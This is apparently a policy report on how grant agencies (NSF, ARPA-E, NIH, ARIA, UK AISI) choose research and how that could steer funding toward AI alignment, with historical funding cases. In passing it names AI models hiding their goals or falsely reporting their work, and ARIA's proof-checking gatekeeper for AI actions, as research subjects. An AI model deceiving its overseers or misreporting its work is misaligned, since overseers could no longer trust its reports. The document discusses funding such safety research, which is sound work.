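The administration defends the order by arguing that grants too often go to applicants who can afford expert help, that agencies duplicate one another's work, and that too much research is unfocused and has little social value. There is also a democratic argument for it. Voters can remove a president whose appointees fund the wrong things, but they have no say over a program officer.

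Opponents see the executive order as a threat to scientific judgment. Seger (2025), writing for a federation of biological science societies in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, called the order an attempt to "subvert existing agency peer review processes." Government Executive (2025) reported that federal employees who manage grants worried about political interference and added bureaucracy.

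The order and the 2026 advice conflict less than they appear to, because officers gain freedom from outside reviewers but lose it to the appointees above them. At NSF, an award for a workshop costing up to $200,000 no longer needs outside review, but it still needs the signature of the agency's chief science officer. NSF attributes the signature requirement to the executive order. An officer could therefore organize such a workshop on supervising AI agents without consulting outside scientists, but would still need a senior official's approval.

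Efforts to extend political control have met resistance. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reported that in July 2026 NSF proposed grant rules that would send funding recommendations through senior leadership and allow it to end awards because of "changes in priorities." After receiving more than 3,200 comments, NSF removed the provisions tied to the White House budget office's unfinished rule, including those that would have made grants easier to cancel, according to *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026). *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026) reported that the administration also backed away from a separate order that would have given Trump more influence over health grants, though the order could return in another form. Neither change repeals the 2025 executive order.

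An officer who wants to fund alignment research can still make a case that appointees may accept. The 2025 AI Action Plan called for research on interpretability and control, so a project described as "reliable control of AI agents" has more support in White House documents than the same project described as "AI safety." Officers may also help write the award's public title and summary, which must explain how the project serves the national interest. Some relabeling may therefore come from the officer rather than the researcher.

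### Managers who start with an idea

An NSF program officer mostly chooses among ideas that researchers propose. A DARPA program manager starts with a technical goal, persuades the agency to pay for it, and then looks for teams to pursue it. Managers usually stay only a few years, so a program depends heavily on the person who designed it.

Erica Fuchs (2010), in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, studied how DARPA's managers supported new computing technologies before and after major changes in the agency's formal organization, and found that their informal methods had survived. Managers kept in constant contact with researchers, matched emerging ideas to military needs, introduced groups that had not worked together, and funded competing technologies. An alignment program could use the same methods to bring together control engineers, who know how to prove properties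 of machines, and researchers who study how chatbots fail. An NSF officer can encourage such a collaboration at a workshop but has to wait for someone to propose it as a project.

Fuchs's case study explains how managers work but doesn't show that they choose better than reviewers. Closer evidence comes from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, where outside experts score proposals but program directors don't have to follow the scores. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used the agency's internal records to compare the proposals directors chose with those that would have been chosen on scores alone.

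The directors favored proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer rated the proposal highly. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that this led ARPA-E to fund more uncertain and creative ideas. Such a preference should help many alignment proposals, because researchers in the field agree so little on methods.

Picking divisive projects is only useful if enough of them succeed. In a separate study, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) followed 25 clean-energy startups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. These companies patented more than rejected applicants and other comparable startups, but had no clear business advantage over the other startups. The results reflect ARPA-E's money and close management as well as its choices, so they can't show whether overruling reviewers helped.

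In *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (2020), Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness studied staff discretion in awarding NIH fellowships to scientists who had recently finished a doctorate. Reviewers score the applicants, but NIH staff can skip someone with a better score to fund someone with a worse one. Ginther and Heggeness found that the reviewers' scores were better than the staff's choices at predicting who would later have a successful independent research career.

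The NIH study suggests that giving staff more discretion doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. But NIH staff were choosing people, whereas ARPA-E's directors were choosing technical projects they would then manage. NIH staff may also have passed over a stronger candidate to support a subject their institute needed, and a measure of career success would count that as a mistake even if it achieved what the institute wanted. The study is therefore better evidence against using officers to spot talent than against using them to steer research.

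### One director's plan for safe AI

In the UK, ARIA gave this kind of authority to someone with a definite view of alignment. The £59 million Safeguarded AI program began with a thesis by its program director, David Dalrymple, who proposed building a "gatekeeper" to check an AI system's actions before it takes them. People would describe the relevant part of the world in a mathematical model and specify which outcomes are unacceptable. The gatekeeper would allow an action only with a proof that the risk of those outcomes stays below an agreed limit.

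An AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid might propose shutting down a power station for an hour. The gatekeeper would use a model of the grid to check whether the shutdown could cause a blackout, and would block it unless the AI system could prove that the chance was low enough. This requires a language for writing such models, AI that can produce the proofs, and real applications to test them on. Dalrymple's program divided its funding among these three areas.

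It is unclear whether anyone can write a good enough model. Engineers understand power grids well, but a proof about a patient or a city is only as reliable as the model behind it. A panel of alignment researchers would probably have split over the plan, and might well have preferred a dozen smaller, less closely related projects. Stone has promised that NSF will specify "the objective, never the method," so an NSF officer could ask for an AI system that never causes a blackout but couldn't require every team to use proofs.

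In late 2025 ARIA dropped part of the plan, a competition to give £18 million to a single organization for the machine-learning research. It put more weight on the mathematical tools because general-purpose AI models were improving so quickly at mathematics and programming. If any good model can write the proofs, there is less reason to pay for a specialized one. Computer-checked proofs of famous mathematical problems have since made that judgment look sound, though proving something about a power grid, unlike proving a theorem in pure mathematics, also requires an accurate model of the grid.

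A committee would probably have taken longer to change course. NSF reused the 2023 text of its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call for a second round, even though chatbots had transformed the field in the meantime. But a director who drops a competition quickly can waste the work of everyone preparing to enter it.

Coherence has a similar drawback, because projects that share an assumption can all fail together. Suppose a funder supports ten projects, each with a 20 percent chance of success. If the projects are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 11 percent. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being right, and all succeed when it is, the average number of successes is still two, but the chance that all ten fail is 80 percent. Accepting that risk makes sense when the projects are worth much more together, as the parts of a gatekeeper are, but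 less sense for studies of how people supervise AI agents, where each result is useful by itself.

A funder can reduce its dependence on one person's view by hiring directors who disagree. Splitting Safeguarded AI's budget equally between two directors would give each £29.5 million, more than NSF budgeted for both rounds of its safety program. A second director who doubted that anyone could model the world accurately enough for a safety proof could have used that money to study how to detect and contain an AI system's mistakes without one.

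## What review panels favor

A program officer who wants to fund an unusual proposal usually starts from the scores reviewers have given it. How the agency combines those scores affects which proposals the officer has to defend.

NIH has long had the most formal review system. In the decades that most of the research covers, one to three reviewers read each application and gave it a preliminary score, and the panel dropped 40 to 50 percent of applications without discussion. All panel members scored the rest after discussing them. NIH averaged the scores and converted the average into a percentile, which ranks an application against others that the same panel reviewed. Its institutes then usually funded applications in order until the money ran out, at a point called the funding line. In 2013 they funded only 14 percent of applications.

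Suppose two alignment proposals compete for one grant, and three reviewers score each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Proposal A is a modest extension of existing chatbot tests and gets 4, 4 and 4. Proposal B, a new way to detect whether a model is hiding its goals, gets 5, 5 and 1.

| Rule (invented scores) | A: 4, 4, 4 | B: 5, 5, 1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.00 | 3.67 | A |
| Middle score | 4 | 5 | B |
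| One reviewer can champion a proposal | No top score | Two top scores | B |
| One reviewer can veto a proposal | No low score | One low score | A |

When scores are averaged, B loses by a third of a point, although two of the three reviewers scored it higher than A. If the third reviewer had given B a 2, the proposals would have tied. A rule that lets one reviewer champion a proposal would reverse the result if either of B's two supporters championed it.

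Whether B deserves to win depends on why the third reviewer gave it a 1. That reviewer may dislike the whole approach, or may be the only one to notice that the detection method can't work. Neither averaging nor a champion rule distinguishes between these cases.

According to *Choose Your Moments*, agencies typically use a simple average of reviewers' scores, which makes it harder for novel ideas to win because reviewers rarely all rate them highly. In a choice experiment for that paper, active biomedical researchers systematically departed from simple averaging. Reviewers also seem to weigh a proposal's risks more heavily than its strengths. *Peer review* (2022) reports that, in an experiment with mock reviewers' comments, risks predicted a proposal's scores better than strengths did.

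### How far reviewers agree

A proposal's scores depend heavily on who reviews it. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality, and the outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer scored consistently, but reviewers differed in how they converted the number of weaknesses into a score. One might call an application with three weaknesses excellent, while another would mark it down sharply.

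All of these applications had won NIH funding, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The reviewers therefore had to tell good applications from excellent ones, which is harder than spotting bad ones. But agreement was also low when 412 scientists each reviewed three proposals from a set of 48, half of which NIH had turned down.

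Pier's group found in earlier research that discussion among reviewers increased disagreement between panels, Biocompare reports. Members of a panel may come to agree with one another while separate panels reach different conclusions, so an applicant who hears that a panel was unanimous learns little about what another panel would have decided.

The largest recent study covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and from chance. A single review had a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging several independent reviews raises reliability according to a standard formula:

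*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

At the Norwegian Research Council, a single review had a reliability of 0.23. At that level, two reviews, NSF's new minimum, would give a reliability of 0.37, and four would give 0.54. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 11 reviews.

Suppose 100 proposals compete for 15 grants, scores follow a bell curve, and the panel's average scores have a reliability of 0.5. A second panel of the same size would choose only about 6 of the same 15 winners, compared with about 2 for a random draw. Even with a reliability of 0.75, the two panels would share only about 8 winners.

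Some funders report much better agreement. Reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie grants, which support researchers' training and mobility, agreed closely both before and after discussion, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*. The high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. If nearly every proposal deserves between 85 and 95 points out of 100, two reviewers can differ by only a few points on each one and still rank them quite differently, so high agreement can occur alongside low reliability.

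Panels are probably better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. When money is short, programs have to choose among the strong proposals, which are the ones reviewers agree on least.

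### Whether scores predict results

Even so, scores partly predict what a grant will produce. Among 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers and 14 percent fewer patents. These comparisons adjust for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, so the panels weren't simply rewarding established names. The relationship was strongest among the best-scoring grants.

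But grants with similar scores had very different results. The median grant in this group led to 116 citations, while the mean was 291 because a few grants led to far more. Among the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth, the score explained only about 1 percent of the variation in productivity.

These results are compatible with the low agreement that Pier and colleagues found. NIH's final score averages the opinions of a whole panel, which cancels out some individual reviewers' quirks, and a sample of over 100,000 grants can reveal a relationship too faint to see in 25 applications. Following the scores benefits a funder choosing thousands of grants but is very little help to a program officer deciding between two strong alignment proposals.

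The data cover only grants that NIH funded, so they can't show how many good ideas it rejected. About 1 percent of the grants had scores so poor that NIH almost certainly funded them out of order, and these did better than their scores predicted. This hints that some good ideas do get rejected, and it supports letting staff make rare exceptions, though the result may not hold if exceptions become common.

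### Novelty and closeness to the subject

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports on a real grant competition run at an American medical school to find out how reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas. Each of 142 accomplished researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, on a scale from 1 to 10. Applicants and reviewers did not know one another's identities.

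Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals on subjects they knew well. Those furthest from a proposal's subject scored it about one point higher than those closest to it. Because reviewers were assigned at random, Boudreau and colleagues could attribute this difference to closeness to the subject. They suggest that experts notice more of a proposal's faults.

Highly novel proposals also got lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's medical keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. In their main estimate, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty came from the most novel proposals.

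The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness because experimenters cannot assign novelty at random. The 2.7-point gap appears only after adjusting for the subject, the applicant's record and features of the proposal such as its number of references. Without adjustments the gap was 0.25 points, so the actual ranking would have shown little sign of a penalty. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that very novel proposals really were worse bets.

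By contrast, Li (2017) found in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* that reviewers on NIH panels were both biased in favor of work in their own area and better informed about it. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Panels with close reviewers were better at picking applications that later earned many citations. Excluding those reviewers would have reduced the average quality of funded projects by around 3 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

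The two findings probably differ because of what the reviewers knew. At the medical school, reviewers could judge only the science, and the experts among them found more to criticize. At NIH, reviewers knew who had applied, so they could help applicants whose work they used in their own research. "Close" also meant an overlap of subjects at the medical school but a link to a particular scientist at NIH. Hiding applicants' names might therefore reduce favoritism, but the medical school's reviewers were harsher on familiar subjects even with names hidden.

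Panels also seem to penalize researchers for changing direction, even though funders often want them to. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied the renewal of more than 100,000 NIH grants in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* They measured risk in four ways, including how far a project moved from the investigator's earlier work. On all four measures, NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was sharper for new investigators. If computing panels behave similarly, a database specialist who wins a grant to study AI agents will have a harder time getting a second one.

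However, a panel considering a renewal can see how the first project went, and risky projects fail more often. In a 2023 paper for Brookings, Azoulay proposed using NIH's records of all applications, including rejected ones, to check whether the same penalty exists when researchers first apply.

### Reviewing a young field

Researchers have found that NIH reviewers are both better informed and more biased about work close to their own. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15 percent more disagreement when funders had chosen reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, although those reviewers may have received the most complex applications. NSF has acknowledged that it struggles to recruit reviewers in small or fast-moving fields. None of these studies covers alignment panels, so applying the results to alignment involves some inference.

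An agency seems to have two imperfect ways to review a proposal on AI deception. It can send the proposal to a general computing panel, with experts on databases, robotics and security. They would probably be more lenient than alignment specialists, but worse at telling whether the experiment can distinguish deception from an ordinary error. Or the agency can recruit alignment specialists, who would be more likely to notice if it can't. But the field is so small that many of them will have cited the applicant or worked with someone who has.

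A small group of reviewers may also share a view about which approaches are worth funding. This is hard to detect because their agreement looks like reliable judgment. The formula for averaging reviews assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. Suppose a field has 40 qualified reviewers, of whom 32 think that mathematical proofs of AI safety are hopeless. Four reviewers chosen at random will all come from the 32 about 39 percent of the time. Such a panel will give a proposal on proofs consistently low scores, and if the 32 are wrong, adding more reviewers from among them won't correct the error.

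Alignment researchers disagree so much about methods that the field as a whole is unlikely to be this uniform. A single panel is more likely to be, and its decisions may depend on which camp the program officer's contacts belong to.

NSF's review criteria could create a further disadvantage. The National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) reports that 61 percent of respondents to a staff survey gave more weight to intellectual merit than to broader impacts, the criterion that covers benefits to society. Nearly all found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but little more than half thought the same of broader impacts. This would probably hurt a study of how people supervise AI agents, which may have modest scientific novelty but large practical value. The board recommends inviting reviewers from a wider range of disciplines and employers, which could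 bring in more alignment researchers from nonprofits and companies.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

UK AISI had to solve the reviewer problem for an entire program. It reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most about one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and about three in five of those were funded, so at least 94 percent of the rejections came in the first stage.

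In that stage, applicants submitted an expression of interest with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. They could also list five earlier publications or other outputs. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that AISI checked eligibility and then passed the applications to its research sponsors, the experts it assigns to work with applicants. AISI planned to announce the results about a week after the deadline, which left very little time to review more than 800 applications, even if the sponsors began reading early.

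The applications had to meet five criteria:

- **Relevance:** the project fits the fund's objectives and addresses a well-defined problem.
- **Feasibility:** the team can reach its goals with the time and money requested.
- **Innovation:** the idea goes beyond incremental improvements to existing work.
- **Actionability:** the research has tangible outputs and a way for others to use them.
- **Capacity:** the team has the expertise and track record to carry it out.

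AISI required applications to pass all five tests. This is stricter than averaging scores, because an outstanding idea can't make up for a weak plan. If the tests are independent, a proposal with an 80 percent chance of passing each one has about a 33 percent chance of passing all five.

The innovation test should help counter the penalty for novelty that Boudreau and colleagues found. The feasibility and capacity tests are likely to have the opposite effect. AISI wanted people who had never considered alignment, but it told career changers who asked about applying that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. Established economists such as Bergemann and Morris, with decades of research on incentives, had much more to show than a recent graduate with an equally good idea.

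The actionability test may have been hardest for theorists. A mathematician who hoped to prove a theorem about AI agents had to explain who would use it, which can be difficult before the theorem has been formulated.

Shortlisted applicants worked with a sponsor for three to four weeks to improve their proposals. A separate panel then assessed the full applications and made recommendations to a selection board, which made the final decisions. UK AISI kept the sponsors off the panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias." AISI also told applicants that each co-funder could score applications by its own criteria. A company or foundation could therefore favor proposals the panel had ranked lower, at least with its own money.

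Because the sponsors did not sit on the panel, they could not judge proposals they had helped to write. But they had also chosen which proposals the panel would see, so they probably had more influence than the panel on the kinds of research in the final 60. AISI did not name the reviewers in its guidance for applicants, so it is hard to judge how many approaches to alignment they represented.

AISI also gave no individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants. An economist who had misunderstood the subject would have received the same answer as one who had a good idea but an unrealistic budget. This is a drawback for a program that hopes to draw people into a new field, though writing 700 explanations would have taken the sponsors' time from other work.

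The 41 shortlisted applicants that AISI rejected are a useful comparison group. AISI could follow them to see how many carry out their alignment projects anyway. With so few people, only a large difference between them and the winners would be convincing.

### Golden tickets and regranting

In their July 2026 memorandum, Kratsios and Vought wrote that conventional peer review "excels at advancing established lines of inquiry." They asked agencies to supplement it with methods better suited to risky research, early-career researchers and ideas that fall between disciplines. They suggested golden tickets, among other methods, and NSF has said it will try them. A reviewer who gave Proposal B a 5 could use a golden ticket to save it despite its score of 1.

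A ticket is only a recommendation, so a program officer or a political appointee could still refuse it. The number of tickets also matters. If a panel has ten reviewers and money for 15 grants, giving each reviewer a ticket would let individuals choose two-thirds of the winners.

One argument against golden tickets is that a single enthusiastic review is weak evidence. When one review has a reliability of 0.23, a proposal that a reviewer scores two points above average is probably only about half a point better than average. If four reviewers give it that score on average, it is probably about 1.1 points better. Funding proposals for their single highest score would therefore often reward luck. But a ticket may be better evidence than a high score, because a reviewer who has only one ticket must choose carefully.

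Favoritism is a second concern. Li's results suggest that the reviewers most able to recognize a good alignment proposal are also the most likely to favor the person who wrote it. Kratsios and Vought told agencies to apply their conflict-of-interest rules strictly to any new method. In a small field, strict rules could bar every qualified reviewer from using a ticket.

Regranting goes further by giving working scientists money to award to others. For example, NSF could give ten researchers $500,000 each to fund alignment projects they know about, including some by students who would never write a full proposal. The regranters could act quickly and draw on knowledge that no panel has. But they can fund only people they have heard of, so the method could easily favor a few well-connected laboratories. Choosing regranters from control engineering, psychology and economics as well as alignment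 would reduce this risk and give researchers in those fields a reason to look for alignment projects.

Kratsios and Vought also suggested "fast grants" for exploratory work, with applications of a few pages and decisions in under a month. These would suit a researcher who wants to check a newly released AI agent for false reports about its work before a newer agent replaces it.

Some critics distrust the wider changes to peer review. NIH has altered its procedures since January 2025 without the standard internal consultation, advisory council oversight or public input, according to 27 UNIHTED's *The Quiet Attack On Science*. The group accuses the administration of trying to replace scientific review with political decisions. Its complaint does not concern golden tickets, but if political appointees can reject any award, they can also reject the unconventional ideas that golden tickets are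 meant to protect.

### Testing review methods

Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to consider setting up units that study which funding methods work and have enough seniority to change practice across the agency. NSF's new Office of Metascience is one such unit. In the 2023 Brookings paper, Azoulay had already proposed four randomized trials of ways to make NIH review less risk-averse.

The office could send the same proposals to panels that average scores and to panels whose members have golden tickets, then compare their choices within months. It would need several panels of each kind, because two ordinary panels already disagree about most of their winners. The comparison would show whether golden tickets lead to more funding for alignment proposals, or for researchers moving in from other fields.

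Finding out whether those proposals turn out better would take much longer. Suppose 4 percent of ordinary grants lead to a major result, and golden tickets double the rate to 8 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, the office would need about 550 grants of each kind. If NSF used tickets for 50 computing grants a year, it would need 11 years to make enough awards, plus several more for the results to appear. By then, AI research will have changed so much that the answer may no longer apply to current questions.

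The office could get earlier evidence by tracking what applicants study after the decision. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to build data systems that link reviewers' scores to later results and track both winners and applicants who narrowly missed funding. Within two or three years, NSF could use such records to estimate how many researchers each review method draws into alignment research, before it knows whose work was best.

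## What directed programs in biomedicine changed

Some directed programs in biomedicine are old enough that historians and economists can compare what the funder wanted with what scientists eventually found. One of the most expensive was a search for a virus that causes cancer in people.

### The search for a cancer virus

By the late 1950s, researchers had shown that viruses cause several cancers in animals such as mice and chickens. In 1958 Congress gave the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of NIH that funds cancer research, an extra $1 million to look for similar viruses in people. Carl Baker, who helped lead this effort and later directed the institute, writes in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* that the aim was to find out whether viruses cause any human tumors and, if so, whether vaccines could prevent them.

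NCI set up a program on leukemia viruses in 1964 and later expanded it into the Special Virus Cancer Program. The National Cancer Act of 1971, which followed a campaign by the activist Mary Lasker, gave the institute more power to direct research through contracts. NCI's budget quadrupled within a few years, the historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project. Over 15 years, NCI spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars on cancer virus research, more than the Human Genome Project cost, according to MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery*.

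Scheffler found no discovery that had persuaded scientists to support this spending. Prominent virologists and doctors doubted that human cancer viruses existed, and Scheffler compares the program to a moonshot aimed at a planet that might not exist. Baker argued that cancer was too deadly to wait for agreement, and at meetings liked to count how many people had died of it in the past few minutes. NCI borrowed planning methods from NASA and the defense industry, and prepared for every stage from finding a virus to mass-producing a vaccine.

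The polio vaccine had made this seem realistic, because it arrived much sooner than most experts had predicted. It also left many polio virologists without a problem to work on, and some of them moved to cancer viruses. They probably lost little by switching, since they could use the same skills and much of the same equipment. A funder that wants researchers for a new subject may do well to look in a neighboring field that has just solved its main problem.

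NCI relied mainly on contracts. In fiscal 1972 the program distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, which averaged about $321,000 each, compared with $60,000 for NIH's virology grants. These figures come from a review led by the biologist Norton Zinder, which The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* covered in March 1974. About $58 million of the virology grant money also went to cancer-related research, so the program supplied roughly 42 percent of NIH's spending on cancer-related virology. Its money went to far fewer scientists than the grant money did.

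Zinder's committee found that most members of the groups reviewing contracts held generous contracts themselves. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. NCI renewed contracts almost automatically, which Zinder's committee thought partly explained the "poor quality of some of the research." Scientists outside the program sometimes couldn't get the materials it produced. Zinder's committee recommended ending every contract within three years and making the contractors compete with everyone else.

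The dispute was mostly about who received the money and who judged the work. The committee did not object to the subject or the amount of money. It thought viruses probably caused some human cancers, and it wanted NCI to keep supplying standard viruses, cells and animals, which ordinary review panels would never have funded. Scientists outside the program had complained the loudest, and they stood to gain the most from open competition.

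### What the search found

Scientists never found one virus that accounted for human cancer, but they did find oncogenes, which are genes that can cause cancer when activated. Some animal tumor viruses carry a gene that makes cells cancerous, and researchers discovered that healthy cells contain close relatives of these genes. The viruses had picked up their versions from the animals they infected. A cell could therefore become cancerous without any virus if one of its own genes went wrong.

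Historians have often treated this discovery as a break with the virus program. Scheffler and Aviles argue in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (2022) that it came directly out of the program, whose research undermined its founding assumption.

Patients waited a long time to benefit. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991, two decades after the National Cancer Act, and much of the later fall came from people smoking less. Drug combinations that cured most testicular cancers in the 1970s came from research on chemotherapy, not from virology. The best-known treatment to come out of oncogene research is Gleevec, a leukemia drug that US regulators approved in 2001. It blocks the protein made by a damaged human gene, and scientists had first found a relative of that gene in a mouse leukemia virus. In *How Tumor Virology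 Evolved into Cancer Biology and Transformed Oncology* (2017), Harold Varmus, who shared a Nobel Prize for showing that a viral cancer gene came from normal cells, connects the study of tumor viruses to such targeted therapies.

The program also helped with AIDS, a disease that was unknown when the program began. HIV, which causes AIDS, is a retrovirus, a virus that copies its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects. NCI had paid for years of work on retroviruses because many animal tumor viruses belong to this group, so researchers had methods and materials ready when AIDS appeared in 1981. Shobita Parthasarathy, in a review of Aviles's *An Ungovernable Foe*, also credits the institute's virus research with a large part in the development of the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer. NCI had set out to make a vaccine against a cancer virus, but the one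 it contributed to came decades later and targeted a different virus from the ones it had spent most of its money on.

How much of this would have happened without the program is uncertain. Scheffler thinks the link between retroviruses and the genetics of cancer would probably have taken "quite a while" longer to emerge. That is an expert's judgment, and nobody can check what would have happened if NCI had given out the same money through open grants. More than half of NIH's spending on cancer virology in 1972 went through grants, so some of the discoveries would surely have come anyway. Baker gives the program more credit, saying it laid the groundwork for molecular biology and biotechnology as well as AIDS research, but he is defending his own record.

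The strongest case for the program is the research materials it produced. In the late 1950s, laboratories' cell cultures were often mislabeled or contaminated with other viruses. NCI's contractors produced reliable cell lines, antibodies and virus samples in large quantities. Researchers proposing their own projects were unlikely to do this work, because a scientist who spent three years cleaning up other people's cell lines would have had little to show a grant panel.

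### Five percent for ethics

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, included a more modest effort to steer research. James Watson, the first head of NIH's genome office, announced in 1988 that the office would spend part of its budget on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the research. Watson and his colleagues wanted to anticipate problems such as insurers refusing to cover people with risky genes, and to reassure a public that remembered how governments had abused genetics earlier in the century.

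NIH began by setting aside about 3 percent of its genome budget and increased this to 5 percent, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American funder, set aside about 3 percent. The US government spent roughly $2.7 billion on the project in 1991 dollars, so 3 to 5 percent comes to between $80 million and $135 million.

This was a huge sum for philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, who need little equipment, and it created a field. Researchers studied how people react to genetic test results, who should see those results, and what DNA donors need to know before they consent. NIH later paid for university centers on the subject, and funders in Canada and Europe started similar programs. Some of these researchers would have written about genetics anyway, and nobody knows how many. But the area had few full-time specialists in 1988,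 and 20 years later it had journals, conferences and careers. The money almost certainly kept some people on the subject who would otherwise have studied something else.

Critics complained that this scholarship changed little. The House Committee on Government Operations argued in 1992 that the program had no means of turning research into policy. A professor could publish evidence that employers might misuse genetic tests, and no one in government had to respond. Others objected that the agencies sequencing the genome also ran the program. Its grantees mostly studied what society should do with the results and seldom asked whether the scientists should change what they were doing.

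The record is somewhat better than that. In 1995 a working group connected to the program recommended barring insurers from using genetic information to deny coverage. In 2008, 13 years later, Congress banned genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment. Patient groups and leading geneticists had also campaigned for the law, so the program deserves only part of the credit. The science also changed in at least one respect, when the two agencies issued guidance in 1996 on informed consent and on protecting the identity of people whose DNA the project sequenced. However, the ordinary rules on human research pointed toward similar protections.

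The genome project is an obvious model for reserving part of an AI budget for safety. Five percent of NSF's AI spending in fiscal 2023 would have been about $40 million, four times the annual budget of its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, and the amount would grow with the budget. Judging by the genome project, such a set-aside would probably produce a community of researchers within a decade, but the people building AI systems could easily ignore its findings unless someone had a duty to respond to them.

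The comparison is too pessimistic in one way. A lawyer who identified a problem with genetic testing usually needed Congress or a regulator to fix it. But if a safety researcher invents a better way to detect an AI agent's false reports, a company could adopt it the next month because it improves the product.

The comparison with ELSI is too optimistic in other ways. AI research is much easier to relabel as safety research than DNA sequencing was to relabel as legal scholarship. An agency that had to spend 5 percent on safety could meet the target by reclassifying projects it already funded. The agencies that paid for ELSI research also paid for most of the American sequencing, at least until a private company began competing in 1998, so they could change how laboratories treated DNA donors by changing the terms of their grants. NSF has no comparable leverage over the companies that build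 the largest AI models.

### Refusing to pay for new stem cell lines

A funder can also steer research by withholding money. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos, which many Americans considered wrong. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing lines of these cells, but not the creation or study of new ones. States, companies and charities could still fund that work.

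Bush wanted to keep taxpayers from paying for the destruction of more embryos, not to reduce stem cell research. His policy was the first to let federal grants support work on these cells. But many scientists had expected more generous rules, and most of the approved lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them less useful for developing treatments. Any laboratory that used both approved and unapproved lines had to keep its federally funded work physically separate. Fred Gage, who studied brain cells at the Salk Institute, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field."

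In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how many other scientists did the same. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells published before the policy and counted the later papers that cited them, separating those by American scientists from those by scientists elsewhere. They repeated the count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that technique in 1998, and it attracted similar excitement, but the government placed no restrictions on it. If the American share of follow-up research fell for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was a likely cause.

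Furman and colleagues found that American stem cell research was 35 to 40 percent below what they would have expected. The gap was widest in 2002 and 2003, at about 59 percent, and averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect it.

Rich universities led the recovery. Output fell by about a third at the top 25 American universities and by 46 percent at other American institutions. The top universities had almost fully recovered by the end of the period. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Working with scientists abroad also helped. American scientists' papers with foreign coauthors dipped in 2001 but showed no clear effect after that, while papers with only American authors fell much further. State funding arrived too late to explain the start of the recovery.

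Part of the early decline can't be due to the policy itself. American output was already down by about half in 2001, but Bush didn't announce the policy until August of that year. Since a new project takes at least six months to produce a paper, most of the papers published in 2001 came from work begun before the announcement. Furman and colleagues attribute that year's fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration stopped NIH from funding stem cell proposals the agency had already invited. If they are right, scientists began to leave when they only suspected that they wouldn't get funding.

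The estimates also compare the United States with the rest of the world, so they can't fully distinguish a US decline from faster growth abroad. Britain, Israel, Singapore and others were increasing their support for stem cell research at the time. The comparison with RNA interference adjusts for the general growth of science abroad, but not for other countries' special efforts on stem cells.

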